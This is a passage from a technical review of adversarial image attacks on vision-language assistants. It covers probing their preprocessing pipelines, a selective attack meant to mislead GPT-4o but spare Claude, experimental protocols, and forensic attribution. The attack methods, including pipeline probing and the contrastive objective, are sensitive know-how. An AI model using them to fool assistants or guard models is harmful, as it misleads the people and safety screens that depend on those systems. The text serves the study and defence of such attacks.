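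Two-by-two merging, as in Qwen's models, would explain why the inferred patches for Claude and GPT-4.1-mini are half as wide as the documented squares. But accuracy might also drop if Claude's patches were really 28 pixels wide, because coloured squares of 42 or 70 pixels would still hide every second edge between patches. Hu and colleagues tested periods from 8 to 27 pixels for Claude 3.7, so they never compared 14 with 28. Results from Qwen3-VL, which does merge its patches, indirectly support the smaller value, because its accuracy also dropped at 48 and 80 pixels, which are odd multiples of 16.

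Vendors can also reveal these settings through their prices. According to Anthropic's guide from the time of Claude 3.7, the API charged one token per 750 pixels, the area of a square about 27.4 pixels wide. The guide also listed the largest images the API would accept without resizing, and six of the nine different side lengths were multiples of 28. Without sending a query, a careful reader could have guessed the 28-pixel square that Anthropic now publishes.

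### Why alignment affects the answer

Evidence from *Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Hu and colleagues go too far in describing the edges as erased when the model cuts the image into patches. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained small networks to read the colours of a grid from the output of two open models' vision encoders, which process the image before the language model receives it. With one grid square per patch, these networks identified every colour correctly. Accuracy was generally higher when squares and patches lined up than at neighbouring grid sizes, the reverse of the counting result.

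Someone who knows the colour of every patch can work out where the edges are. So, at least in those models, dividing the image into patches preserves the information needed for counting, and the failure must arise later, in how the model uses that information.

Text recognition also depends on how an image aligns with the model's patches. *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (2026) tested DeepSeek-OCR, a model that reads text from images using 16-pixel patches, by shifting images in two-pixel steps. At text densities where errors had begun to fluctuate, nearly all the badly read samples became almost perfectly readable at some position. The paper attributes the errors to patch boundaries that split characters.

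Alignment can thus help or harm a model, depending on the task. The probing method needs only a regular pattern, so this doesn't cast doubt on a period that has already appeared. But it weakens any conclusion drawn from a smooth curve, because a model that learned to compare neighbouring patches could count the squares correctly at every size, even if its patch size and pipeline were unchanged. Hu and colleagues found the same drops in Claude 4.5 despite its stronger reasoning, but did not test any Gemini model or the Claude and GPT models released in 2026.

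### False periods and other causes of error

To avoid judging the curves by eye, Hu and colleagues compare accuracy at multiples of each candidate period with accuracy at all other sizes. They then shuffle the accuracies among the sizes many times and count how often shuffling produces an equally strong drop. The p-value is small if this rarely happens.

This test doesn't always single out one period. For GPT-4o on the 448-pixel canvas, periods of 14 and 21 both had a p-value of 0.0001, and the drop was stronger for 21. A period of 21 also scored well for Claude 3.7. Hu and colleagues explain this result by noting that 21 is one and a half times 14. With that period, every second edge falls between patches. Yet 24, which is one and a half times 16, had p-values of only 0.28 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.29 for GPT-4o on the 512-pixel canvas, so the explanation is incomplete. Chance may have contributed,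 since a 6 × 6 grid on a 448-pixel canvas has room for only three multiples of 21.

For GPT-4o, the results on the other canvases rule out a period of 21 on the 448-pixel canvas. That period would become 24 on a 512-pixel canvas, where 16 clearly fits the data better. An attacker who used only one canvas could easily have chosen the wrong period.

Changing an image's size can also cause errors unrelated to hidden edges. In *Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026) changed the height or width of images by one pixel and asked seven open VLMs questions about them. On average, answers switched between right and wrong 5.59 percentage points more often when the change also altered the number of tiles or the arrangement of tokens. In one example, a one-pixel change in height reduced the number of tiles from four to two in MiniCPM-V-4.5, and a correct answer became wrong.

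Every extra pixel in D adds six pixels to the side of an unpadded grid, so a sweep crosses many such thresholds. They are unlikely to explain the regular drops, because they depend on the size of the whole image, and their spacing in D would therefore change with the number of squares in the grid. But Hu and colleagues report that the method also worked on GPT-4.1-mini with 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 grids. The padded sweeps cross no thresholds, since the canvas stays the same size. A threshold could well cause a single dip in an unpadded sweep, which is a good reason to ignore dips that don't recur.

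Rounding can hide drops as well. Alibaba Cloud's sample code rounds each side of an image to a multiple of 32. A 6 × 6 grid of 48-pixel squares is 288 pixels wide, a multiple of 32, so the code leaves it unchanged. A 5 × 5 grid of the same squares is 240 pixels wide, so the code would resize it and the squares' edges would no longer line up with the patches. A tester who doesn't know the rounding rule should try several grids.

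### When the pipeline cannot be identified

The method assumes that the pipeline doesn't crop the image and treats height and width alike. Cropping moves the grid relative to the patches, so squares of the right size may no longer line up with them. Hu and colleagues suggest checking for cropping by placing markers or short words within a few pixels of each border and asking the model to report them. Padding that centres the image would also move the grid, but a marker test wouldn't detect it because no markers would be missing. Anthropic pads only the bottom and right, which leaves the grid in place.

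Some pipelines have no single input size to find. The software may choose crops based on the image's content, send different images through different routes, or vary the resizing at random. For these pipelines, Hu and colleagues say the right conclusion is "non-identifiable" rather than a forced estimate. They also suggest random preprocessing as a countermeasure to probing.

Even a successful sweep describes only the sizes it covers. The largest squares that Hu and colleagues report for Claude made a grid 504 pixels wide, whereas the API accepted square images of up to 1092 pixels without resizing them. Their result shows how the pipeline treats small images, but not where shrinking begins. In principle, tests with padded canvases above the limit could show that. For example, if the software shrank a 2184-pixel canvas to 1092 pixels, the formula predicts that the period would double from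 14 to 28 pixels.

### Test patterns for the resizing method

None of the three stages identifies the interpolation kernel, the library or the normalisation constants. The consistency test could perhaps be adapted to identify the kernel, by resizing images to the correct size with different kernels and checking which one most often reproduces the original answers. Hu and colleagues did not try this.

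Trail of Bits used test patterns to investigate a model's preprocessing, including checkerboards, concentric circles, horizontal and vertical bands, slanted edges and moiré patterns (false bands that appear when fine patterns overlap). Each resizing method leaves characteristic flaws in such images, such as blurring, false colours or ringing (pale or dark lines beside a sharp edge).

A checkerboard with one-pixel squares turns entirely black or entirely white when nearest-neighbour sampling halves the image's width and height, and uniformly grey when the software averages 2 × 2 blocks. The model's description of the image as black, white or grey therefore reveals something about the resizing kernel. Concentric circles help to reveal aliasing because they contain edges in every direction.

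Trail of Bits also presented the approach at the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2025. According to the company's earlier post, the patterns were usually enough to identify both the algorithm and its implementation. The post gives no error rates or query counts, so it's hard to compare the method's reliability with that of probing patch sizes. The company's successful attacks on Google's products provide some indirect support for the method.

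An attacker must know the kernel to cancel the perturbation exactly in the spared system, but can weaken it there with less information. Hu and colleagues built images meant to mislead GPT-4o and spare Claude 3.7 without first recovering any kernels.

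## Testing selectivity on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7

Hu and colleagues built images to mislead GPT-4o and spare Claude 3.7, and these mostly worked as intended. But the images they built to mislead Claude and spare GPT-4o still misled GPT-4o far more often than Claude. The experiment also does not show whether the models responded differently because of their preprocessing or their networks.

### The contrastive objective

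An ordinary transfer attack looks for one perturbation that misleads several surrogates. Hu and colleagues used three open networks that link images to captions. They averaged the loss over random changes to the image, such as crops and flips, so that the perturbation wouldn't depend on one exact framing. Their selective attack first passes the altered image through simulations of two pipelines, π_A for the target and π_B for the spared system:

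$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{3}\mathbb{E}_a\Big[\ell\big(F_i(a(\pi_A(x+\delta))),t\big)-\alpha\,\ell\big(F_i(a(\pi_B(x+\delta))),t\big)\Big],\qquad \alpha=0.5 .$$

Here F_i is one of the surrogates, a is a random change, and t is the content the attacker wants the model to report. The optimisation lowers the attack loss ℓ when the image goes through the target's preprocessing and, because of the minus sign, raises it when the image goes through the spared model's preprocessing. Both terms use the same surrogates, so only a difference in preprocessing can make the two losses differ.

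If the two pipelines were identical, the terms would partly cancel and leave half the ordinary loss. Halving a loss doesn't move its minimum, so the attacker would get an ordinary adversarial image.

The contrastive objective penalises only movement of the spared system towards the attacker's chosen answer, whereas the camera attack by Phan and colleagues penalised any change in that system's answer. Suppose the spared system gives "lighthouse" a probability of 90%, "teapot" 9%, and "lemons", the attacker's choice, 1%. A perturbation changes these to 10%, 89.9% and 0.1%, so the answer becomes "teapot". With a cross-entropy loss, the attack loss for "lemons" rises from 4.6 to 6.9, which the contrastive objective rewards. The camera attack's penalty would rise from 0.36 to 2.15, which would discourage the change.

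### Results in each direction

The test used 1,000 photographs, each with a true class and a target class, and the usual limit of 8/255. Each assistant described the altered image in at most five sentences. GPT-4.1 then classified the description as matching the true class, the target class, both or neither. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4.1 chose the target class alone.

Hu and colleagues report how often each attack misled each model, but not how often the same image misled one and missed the other. The rates still set limits on that share. If an attack misleads GPT-4o on a share g of images and Claude on a share c, the share that misleads only GPT-4o satisfies

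$$\max(0,\ g-c)\ \le\ \text{GPT-4o only}\ \le\ \min(g,\ 1-c),$$

and swapping g and c gives the limits for Claude. The last two columns of the table follow from this formula.

| Attack | Misled GPT-4o | Misled Claude 3.7 | Misled only GPT-4o | Misled only Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.5% | 13.5% | 65.0–78.5% | 0–13.5% |
| Aimed at GPT-4o | 86.5% | 4.5% | 82.0–86.5% | 0–4.5% |
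| Aimed at Claude 3.7 | 62.5% | 18.5% | 44.0–62.5% | 0–18.5% |

Each selective attack moved both rates in the intended direction. The attack aimed at GPT-4o raised GPT-4o's rate by 8 points and lowered Claude's by 9. The attack aimed at Claude raised Claude's rate by 5 points and lowered GPT-4o's by 16.

Only the images aimed at GPT-4o were selective. At least 82% of them misled GPT-4o but not Claude. The images aimed at Claude misled GPT-4o more than three times as often as Claude, and at least 44% of them misled GPT-4o but not Claude. The data are consistent with none of them misleading Claude alone, because every image that misled Claude may also have misled GPT-4o. This is plausible if some photographs are easier to attack than others.

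Much of the success against GPT-4o came without any effort to spare Claude 3.7. At least 65% of the ordinary adversarial images misled only GPT-4o, and the contrastive objective raised that share by 3.5 to 21.5 points. Claude also resisted two older attacks in the same comparison. SSA-CWA misled GPT-4o 42.3% of the time and Claude 9.1%, while AnyAttack misled GPT-4o 36.3% of the time and Claude 7.8%.

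### What the success rate leaves out

The 4.5% success rate on Claude counts only the images for which Claude reported the target class alone. If Claude described both a lighthouse and a bowl of lemons, GPT-4.1 would choose "both", and the attack would count as a failure. A description of a teapot would also count as a failure. The share of images that changed Claude's answer in some way could therefore be much higher. Hu and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they describe the goal for the spared system as "benign or non-targeted".

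There are also no results for the clean photographs. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the organisers of a 2017 contest made the dataset by collecting images that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelling them with a classifier and checking the labels by hand. A current VLM may still describe some of these images in words that GPT-4.1 can't match to the label, such as "a small dog" where the label names a breed. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing adversarial images on people, avoids this dataset partly because some images carry watermarks or look edited. It also requires clean images that a model can easily classify, since attackers otherwise get some successes "for free".

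The sample may be smaller than 1,000 images. All six rates in the table are multiples of half a percentage point. With 1,000 images, a rate can end in any tenth of a point, and the chance that six unrelated rates would all be multiples of 0.5 is about 1 in 16,000. A sample of 200 images would produce only multiples of 0.5, but so would rounding to the nearest half point.

The number of images matters most for the attack on Claude. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, the rise from 13.5% to 18.5% is about three standard errors with 1,000 images, but only 1.4 with 200, which could easily be chance. The other changes would still be at least two standard errors with 200 images. The table also doesn't indicate that the researchers repeated the queries to allow for varying answers.

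### Whether preprocessing made the difference

Hu and colleagues suggest that the attack hides its signal in frequencies that the target model's pipeline preserves and the spared model's pipeline destroys or distorts. For images aimed at GPT-4o, Claude's pipeline would have to destroy or distort the signal, but it leaves small images at their original size.

The researchers don't state the size of the files they submitted, but copies of the competition's images normally measure 299 × 299 pixels. Anthropic's software shrinks only much larger images, so it would keep all the detail and add nine blank rows and nine blank columns as padding. GPT-4o's low-detail setting, which the researchers used by default, would enlarge the image to 512 × 512, which also discards no detail.

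The explanation would fit even less well if the images were larger. GPT-4o's pipeline would halve the sides of a 1024 × 1024 image and discard much of the perturbation, while Claude's would keep all of it. That would help an attacker mislead Claude and spare GPT-4o, but the attack failed in that direction.

Preprocessing could still matter because it can change the scale of the image. After GPT-4o's software enlarges a 299-pixel image, a 16-pixel patch covers about 9 pixels of the original, whereas a 14-pixel patch in Claude covers 14. The optimisation might find patterns that mislead a network at one scale but not the other. The camera experiments showed something similar with different image processors. However, the random crops in the objective shift the patch grid, so they would work against any pattern that depends on exact alignment.

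The paper does not report two comparisons that would help settle the question. The first is an attack with α set to zero, which would model the target's pipeline without trying to spare the other system. It would show how much of the 8-point gain on GPT-4o came from simulating the right preprocessing. The second is a test with the network held fixed, as in the camera experiments. The researchers already had three surrogates behind both simulated pipelines, and the attack's success rates on them would have shown whether the images were selective on a single network.

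These controls are needed because success rates can shift considerably when an attacker changes parts of the computation unrelated to preprocessing. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared two earlier attacks using the same surrogates, limit and image pairs. The attacks were almost equally successful on GPT-5.5, at 45.4% and 45.3%, but their rates on Gemini 3.5 Flash were 52.5% and 67.3%. Switching from the first attack to the second would therefore seem to aim the images at Gemini, even though neither attack models the pipeline of a particular commercial system.

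### Newer commercial models

No published study seems to have tested selective images on the commercial models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. The most recent results come from ordinary attacks, which do not try to spare any system. In these results Claude models are fooled more often than GPT models, the reverse of the earlier findings. In August 2026 Jia and colleagues misled Claude Opus 5 on 75.6% of images and Gemini 3.7 Flash on 81.2%, compared with 55.7% to 61.4% for the three versions of GPT-5.6. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap, with 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 44.5% for GPT-5.4. Turning on extended reasoning changed the rates in that study by less than three percentage points.

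These numbers aren't directly comparable with those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, because both later studies allowed changes of up to 16 brightness levels, twice the earlier limit, and started from 224 × 224 images. They also counted an attack as successful when GPT-4o rated a model's captions for the altered and target images as sufficiently similar. Still, the ranking of the models within each study shows that Claude's resistance in the earlier test was not a lasting property of Anthropic's models.

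Jia and colleagues used the same 1,000 image pairs for every model, so the formula for joint success implies that between 19.9% and 44.3% of their images must have misled Claude Opus 5 but not GPT-5.6 Luna, the version fooled least often. To demonstrate deliberate selectivity, an attack therefore has to produce this result more often than an ordinary attack does on the same two systems.

### Selectivity from the networks alone

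*Do Deep Minds Think Alike?* tested selectivity on four handwritten-digit classifiers with the same preprocessing. They also shared an architecture, training procedure and training data, and differed only in their random starting weights. For 25 images of a zero, the attack made every possible subset of the four classifiers label the image "nine" while the rest still labeled it "zero". The attacker had the weights of all four.

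Wang and colleagues obtained similar results on ImageNet photographs with three different architectures. Their objective has the same form as the contrastive one, with networks in place of pipelines:

$$\max_\delta\ \sum_{\text{target}}\lambda\,L(F,x+\delta,y)-\sum_{\text{spared}}\lambda\,L(F,x+\delta,y).$$

The loss L grows as a network's prediction moves away from the correct label y, so reversing L for the spared networks keeps their predictions at y. The attack on GPT-4o and Claude instead uses a loss for a chosen wrong answer, and reversing that loss only steers the spared networks away from that answer.

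The results depended heavily on what the attacker knew about the spared network:

| Attacker's knowledge | Success on the target | Success on the spared network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of both networks, no attempt to spare | 99.7–99.9% | 37.9–52.8% |
| Weights of both networks | 98.9–99.9% | 0.04–0.70% |
| Architecture but not weights of the spared network | 88.1–99.7% | 20.6–31.2% |
| Only the answers of both networks | 42.9–57.9% | 17.8–25.1% |

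For the third row, the attacker trained a copy of the spared network. For the last row, which covers ten ImageNet classes, the attacker trained a classifier to predict which networks a perturbation would mislead. Wang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 32 brightness levels, four times the limit in the test on GPT-4o and Claude. Even with this larger limit, sparing a network was much harder when the attacker didn't have its weights, as is always the case with a commercial assistant.

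An attack can also be highly selective without a sparing term. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) attacked guard models, which screen requests before they reach an assistant. They altered harmless photographs so that a guard model would flag them as unsafe. They made each set of images using the weights of one guard model, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The images misled that model in 75.6% to 85.9% of tests, but misled the three other guard models in only 0.7% to 3.7%. So for any pairing of the attacked model with another, at least 71.9% of tests misled the attacked model and not the other.

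The guard models' results are stronger evidence of sparing than the result for Claude. A guard model's verdict is either "safe" or "unsafe", and these models flagged at most 0.4% of the clean images. If a guard model doesn't give the attacker's answer, its verdict is almost certainly unchanged.

Shi and colleagues attribute the low transfer to differences between the models' vision encoders. They didn't swap the encoders and pipelines, so preprocessing may have contributed too. Another of their tests makes preprocessing less likely to be the main cause, though it didn't include resizing. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, JPEG compression reduced the success rate on one guard model from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing reduced it to 61.4%. Both steps alter fine detail considerably, but the attack still succeeded most of the time.

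The number of surrogates probably matters as well. Yuan and colleagues normally computed their images on three networks. With a single network, their success rate fell to 6% on GPT-5.4 and 23% on Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker who optimises against one network tends to exploit its peculiarities, while optimising against several pushes the perturbation towards weaknesses they share.

Such peculiarities can make an image sensitive to preprocessing even if the attacker never considered preprocessing. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) tested images built to mislead one network but not others. When the researchers applied the random changes used in the network's training, the attacked network classified about 86% of these images correctly again. Ordinary PGD images mostly still fooled it. An image that exploits one network may therefore fail behind a second pipeline because of this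 sensitivity alone, and a tester could mistake it for an attack on the preprocessing.

### Random resizing during the attack

Attackers who want an image to survive unknown preprocessing often resize it by a random amount and pad it back to its original size at every step of the computation. Jiang and Chen (2026) show in *The Scissors Effect* that whether this improves transfer depends on how the surrogate was trained, though many researchers assume it always helps.

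The researchers compared an ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate with a robust one, trained on adversarial images to resist them. They measured how often 1,000 altered ImageNet photographs misled four other classifiers. Random resizing raised the average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% with the ordinary surrogate, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% with the robust one. The difference between these effects grew as the researchers applied resizing more often.

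Jiang and Chen offer noise in the gradient as a possible explanation. An ordinary network's gradient changes direction after tiny changes to the image, so averaging over resized copies would remove noise and leave a direction that other networks share. A robust network's gradient is already stable, so resizing would mainly push it away from the best direction. In support of this, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradients at slightly altered copies was 0.64 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.98 for the robust one, where 1 means the same direction.

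In one experiment, a very small amount of robust training reversed the effect of resizing. Against the classifier Swin-B, resizing helped by 13.0 points when the surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50. It hurt by 5.5 points when the surrogate had been trained to resist changes of half a brightness level, and by 12.5 points at two levels. Against a second classifier, it was less clear where the reversal occurred. The effect was also smaller on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 images, and almost disappeared on the similar CIFAR-100.

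Random resizing can weaken an ordinary attack built on a robust surrogate, perhaps by ten points, which exaggerates the advantage of a selective attack built without resizing. The same resizing can also exaggerate the strength of a defence. In the study of GPT-4o and Claude, both the ordinary and the selective attack used random changes, but only the selective one also passed each image through two simulated pipelines. Part of its advantage could come from that extra variety.

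### How to measure selectivity

A convincing test uses two open models, so that the tester can swap their networks and pipelines. The tester can proceed as follows:

1. Ask both complete systems about each clean image several times. Keep the images that both describe correctly and consistently, and report how many fail this check.
2. Build the selective images, and for comparison an ordinary attack, an attack that models the target's pipeline without a sparing term, and random noise of the same size. Use the same surrogates, limit and number of steps for all the attacks.
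3. Run every image through both networks behind both pipelines.
4. Score each image jointly. It passes only if the target system gives the attacker's chosen answer and the spared system gives its clean answer. Record separately when the spared system gives a third answer or mentions both objects.
5. Repeat the queries for any system whose answers vary, and set the rule for combining the replies in advance.
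6. Repeat the experiment in the opposite direction, and at several image sizes.

The four combinations show what separates the two systems:

| Where the attacker's answer appears | What the difference depends on |
|---|---|
| Behind the target's pipeline with both networks, and nowhere else | Preprocessing |
| With the target's network behind both pipelines, and nowhere else | The networks |
| Only with the target's network behind the target's pipeline | Both together |
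| Everywhere except with the spared network behind its own pipeline | Either one is enough to mislead the model |

Repeated queries matter because a single query can miss a partial failure. If the spared system gives the attacker's answer 20% of the time, one query would miss this 80% of the time, five queries 33% of the time and ten queries 11% of the time.

The tester should calculate uncertainty from the joint result for each image. Jiang and Chen repeatedly resample their images with replacement and recalculate the effect each time. Each resample uses the same images for both attacks, so differences in image difficulty don't distort the comparison. For claims about classifiers in general, they resample the classifiers instead, which gives wider intervals for the robust surrogate.

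Their results also varied with the images and software used, so a report has to state both. For the robust surrogate, random resizing reduced success on one classifier by 16.2 points over all images, but by 19.0 points over the images the classifier had labelled correctly. An attack with the same name, surrogate and target succeeded 68.6% of the time in one software library and 42.2% in another, because the libraries differed in step size, number of steps and preprocessing.

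With commercial systems, a tester can imitate part of this exchange by resizing the image before sending it. Suppose a 299-pixel image fools a model that enlarges everything to 512 × 512 pixels, but not a second model that keeps small images at their original size. The tester enlarges the image to 512 × 512 and sends it to the second model, whose network then receives roughly what the first model's preprocessing produces, apart from differences in the kernel, padding and normalisation. If the second model now gives the attacker's intended answer, its own preprocessing had protected it. If it doesn't, the difference probably lies in the network, although a wrong guess about the kernel could have the same result.

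For the reverse test, the tester places the original image in the corner of a blank 512 × 512 canvas, so the picture reaches the network at its original scale, and sends it to the model that was misled. The tester has to treat the clean photograph the same way each time, because enlarging it or surrounding it with blank space may also change a model's answer.

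## Working out which system an image was made for

An investigator usually has less information than a tester: a suspicious file, a wrong description from GPT-4o and perhaps a correct one from Claude. They may want to know whether someone altered the image on purpose, which system the attacker targeted, and who the attacker is. If the image fools only one model, that is evidence mainly about the intended system. It barely helps identify the attacker, since anyone with the same surrogate models and the same assumptions about the two preprocessing pipelines could compute the same image.

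A wrong answer doesn't show that anyone attacked the model, because VLMs also misdescribe ordinary photographs. Automatic detectors make mistakes too. In one test in *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (2021), a classifier correctly identified only 86.4% of unaltered images. At that rate, a service that screened 1,000 unaltered uploads would wrongly flag about 136.

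### How little one result reveals

Suppose an image is known to be adversarial, and it misleads GPT-4o but not Claude 3.7. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, 82% to 86.5% of the images aimed at GPT-4o had this effect, but so did 65% to 78.5% of ordinary adversarial images. The likelihood ratio compares the two explanations:

$$\frac{P(\text{misleads only GPT-4o}\mid\text{aimed at GPT-4o})}{P(\text{misleads only GPT-4o}\mid\text{ordinary attack})}$$

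The likelihood ratio lies between 0.82/0.785 = 1.04 and 0.865/0.65 = 1.33. Hu and colleagues did not calculate it, but it follows from their success rates. An investigator who had assumed that 5% of such images were aimed at GPT-4o and the rest were ordinary attacks would, after this result, raise the 5% to between 5.2% and 6.5%.

An image that misleads only GPT-4o could still have been made to mislead Claude. Between 44% and 62.5% of the images aimed at Claude misled only GPT-4o, so this result is at most about twice as likely for an image aimed at GPT-4o.

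Ten images made by the same method from unrelated photographs would provide more evidence, but only if nearly all of them misled GPT-4o alone:

| Images out of ten that mislead only GPT-4o | Likelihood ratio, aimed at GPT-4o against ordinary attack |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5–17 |
| 9 | 1.2–5.0 |
| 8 | 0.86–1.7 |
| 7 | 0.40–0.80 |

A result of ten out of ten would raise the investigator's estimate that the attacker was aiming at GPT-4o from 5% to between 7.5% and 48%. But an attacker aiming at GPT-4o would get that result only 14% to 23% of the time. Eight out of ten is more typical, and it hardly favours either explanation. The ranges are wide because the published rates don't show how often the same image misled both models.

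The calculation also assumes that nobody selected the images by their effect. If someone posted ordinary adversarial images because they happened not to fool Claude, we could infer nothing from them about the attacker's aim. The rates apply only to these two models and this attack, so the same result with newer models would need a new calculation.

### Replaying the file

Running the exact file through the pipelines the attacker might have targeted gives better evidence. *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* (2019) similarly recommends that investigators run suspicious models in a simulation or controlled environment that recreates the original conditions.

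For a commercial system, the investigator should resubmit the file several times at every setting, because answers vary between runs. GPT-4o's API offers "low", "high" and "auto" detail. "Auto" chooses between the other two, so a user who reports that setting hasn't said which pipeline processed the image. In that case, the investigator should test both "low" and "high".

With an open model, the investigator can change one preprocessing step at a time and see where the attacker's answer disappears:

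| Change to the pipeline | What it suggests if the attacker's answer disappears |
|---|---|
| Blend transparent pixels with a white background instead of dropping the opacity values | The attack depends on how the software decodes the file |
| Use a widened interpolation kernel instead of a fixed-width one | The attack depends on pixels that the fixed-width kernel picks out |
| Change the output size by a few pixels | The attack is fitted to one input size |
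| Shift the picture by one pixel after resizing | The attack depends on its alignment with the patches |

Some adversarial images stop working after almost any small change, so a single failure under different preprocessing isn't enough to identify the target system. The investigator needs controls, such as faint random noise and an ordinary adversarial image of the same strength. If the suspicious image still works after the noise and most other changes but fails whenever the output size differs from 512 pixels, the attacker probably fitted it to that size. Failure after every change shows only that the image is fragile.

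Image-scaling attacks are easier to trace because the investigator doesn't need the target's network. The investigator can shrink the file to many sizes with several libraries and look for a hidden picture. A clear picture that appears at only one size and with only one library is very unlikely to be an accident. However, it identifies only that combination of size and library, which many products may share. Images that exploit opacity values are an extreme case of this sharing, since one image fooled nearly every system tested.

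Yan, Kim and Raich describe a related method in *Forensics for Adversarial Machine Learning through Attack Mapping Identification*. Given a set of attacked examples and a list of possible attack strategies, it estimates what the examples looked like before the attack and uses those estimates to pick the strategy that produced the attacked versions.

### Comparing the perturbation with each null space

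If the clean original exists, the investigator can subtract it from the altered image to get the perturbation δ, then measure how much of it each candidate pipeline would remove. This is a proposed test, not an established forensic method. For a resizing step R, the share of the perturbation's energy in the null space is

$$s = 1-\frac{\|R^{+}R\,\delta\|_2^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2}.$$

The energy is the sum of the squared changes, and R⁺R δ is the part of the perturbation that survives resizing. If the software shrinks each side by a factor of β, the expected share of random noise's energy that resizing removes is 1 − 1/β². That is 75% when each side is halved and about 94% when each side is reduced to a quarter.

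An attacker who deliberately cancelled the perturbation for one system would push this share close to 100%. Rounding fractional values to fit them into an image file would keep it slightly below 100%. With a typical change of five brightness levels and preprocessing that halves the image's width and height, rounding would leave slightly less than 0.1% of the energy outside the null space, compared with 25% for random noise.

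If one system's resizing removes a high share of a pattern's energy, that is weak evidence until the investigator has compared it with the share the other system removes. Bicubic resizing that halves the width removes all the energy of the pattern (1, −3, 3, −1) from the earlier example, and averaging pairs of pixels removes 95%. Both shares are far above the 50% expected for noise when software halves one side, but the system that averages pixels still receives 5% of the pattern's energy.

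Random noise is a poor baseline for adversarial images because a real perturbation may contain more fine or coarse detail than noise does. Ordinary attacks on the same photograph are a fairer baseline. If their null-space shares (the share of each perturbation that the candidate pipeline's resizing step removes) range from 70% to 85%, a share of 80% is unremarkable, but 99.9% would be strong evidence that the attacker meant to spare a system with that resizing step.

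A low share doesn't rule out deliberate sparing. The camera attacks spared other image processors even though visible traces of the perturbation reached them. The test also wouldn't help determine whether an attacker meant to spare Claude if the image is small, because Claude's pipeline doesn't shrink small images. Nor could it distinguish between two kernels with the same null space.

### Inferring the attacked model from the perturbation

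Researchers have also trained networks to recognise how an attacker made an image. The attack method is the easiest part to recover. *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (Nicholson, 2023) reports 99.4% accuracy in identifying the algorithm and its settings among 17 classes. However, the classifier received the perturbations themselves, which an investigator doesn't have without the clean original.

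Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *PRAT*, worked from the altered image alone. They trained a network to estimate the clean image, subtracted that estimate from the altered image, and used the difference to decide which of 13 attack methods had been used. They mixed attacks on three classifiers so that the result wouldn't depend on which model was attacked. Knowing the method doesn't identify the target, because an attacker can use a method such as PGD against any system if they have its weights or those of a surrogate.

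Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, tried to recover properties of the attacked model. They built 135 small image classifiers from five architectures, varying the filter size, the activation function and the share of weights set to zero. They attacked these classifiers with seven methods and trained another network to infer the properties from the resulting adversarial examples.

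The table shows average accuracy for one architecture, ResNet9, on 32 × 32 images. Each of the three properties had three possible values, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Attack | From the altered image | From an estimated perturbation | From the true perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit of 8/255 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 95.1% |
| NES, which estimates gradients from queries | 40.8% | 58.9% | 83.3% |
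| Square, a random search | 38.9% | 44.1% | 44.4% |

Without the clean original, an investigator would have to rely on the estimated perturbation. With 83.2% accuracy per property and independent errors, all three answers would be right only about 58% of the time. Accuracy also fell when the attack method was unlike those in the training data, although training on several methods helped.

The results are more discouraging for transferred attacks, because the method of Yao and colleagues recovers the model on which the attacker computed the image. In an attack on GPT-4o or Claude, that model would be a surrogate. Hu and colleagues used the same surrogates for both assistants, so identifying them would not reveal which assistant was the target. Yao and colleagues also found that images that transfer easily between two models are harder to trace to the right one, because the models' gradients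 are similar. They did not try to recover the preprocessing.

*Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021) reports that, for each attack tested on two sets of small images, a classifier could identify which model an adversarial image was made to fool. The classifier failed to recover the settings of one attack, DeepFool.

Wang and colleagues studied selectivity more directly. Their classifiers predicted from a perturbation alone whether it would fool both of two networks, only the first, only the second, or neither. Test accuracy was 91% to 92% with a separate classifier for each image label, and 75% to 79% with one classifier for all labels, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers had made the perturbations with an ordinary attack on a third network, without aiming at either of the two. A perturbation can therefore contain clear evidence that it will spare a network even if nobody designed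 it to do so.

### Several attackers can explain the same image

*SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) shows mathematically why it is hard to work backwards from an image. It describes an attacker by what the attacker believes about the model, which changes the attacker can make and which result the attacker wants. For linear models, it proves that any attack fits many combinations of these, because whichever two an investigator fixes, some version of the third makes the observed attack the best choice.

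If an attacker changes only the border of a photograph, the image alone doesn't show why. The attacker may believe that the model relies heavily on the border, be unable to edit the centre, or want a result that depends mainly on the border.

In experiments on linear models, Choi and colleagues often found a hypothetical attacker who reproduced the observed attacks almost perfectly but differed greatly from the real one. With slightly more complex polynomial models, they could recover the attacker's abilities and aims almost completely on artificial data by observing many attacks. The attacker's beliefs about the model remained hard to recover. On a scale where 0 is no better than the starting guess and 1 is perfect, the score rose only from 0.46–0.48 with 100 attacks to 0.49–0.50 with 5,000.

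An investigator needs to recover those beliefs to learn which system the attacker had in mind. More images from the same attacker may not settle the question. An inaccurate reconstruction can still be useful, since training a model against the reconstructed attacker gave roughly 90% to 100% of the benefit of knowing the real one. The experiments used models with at most 30 inputs, so the numbers don't carry over to VLMs.

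### Tracing a copy prepared in advance

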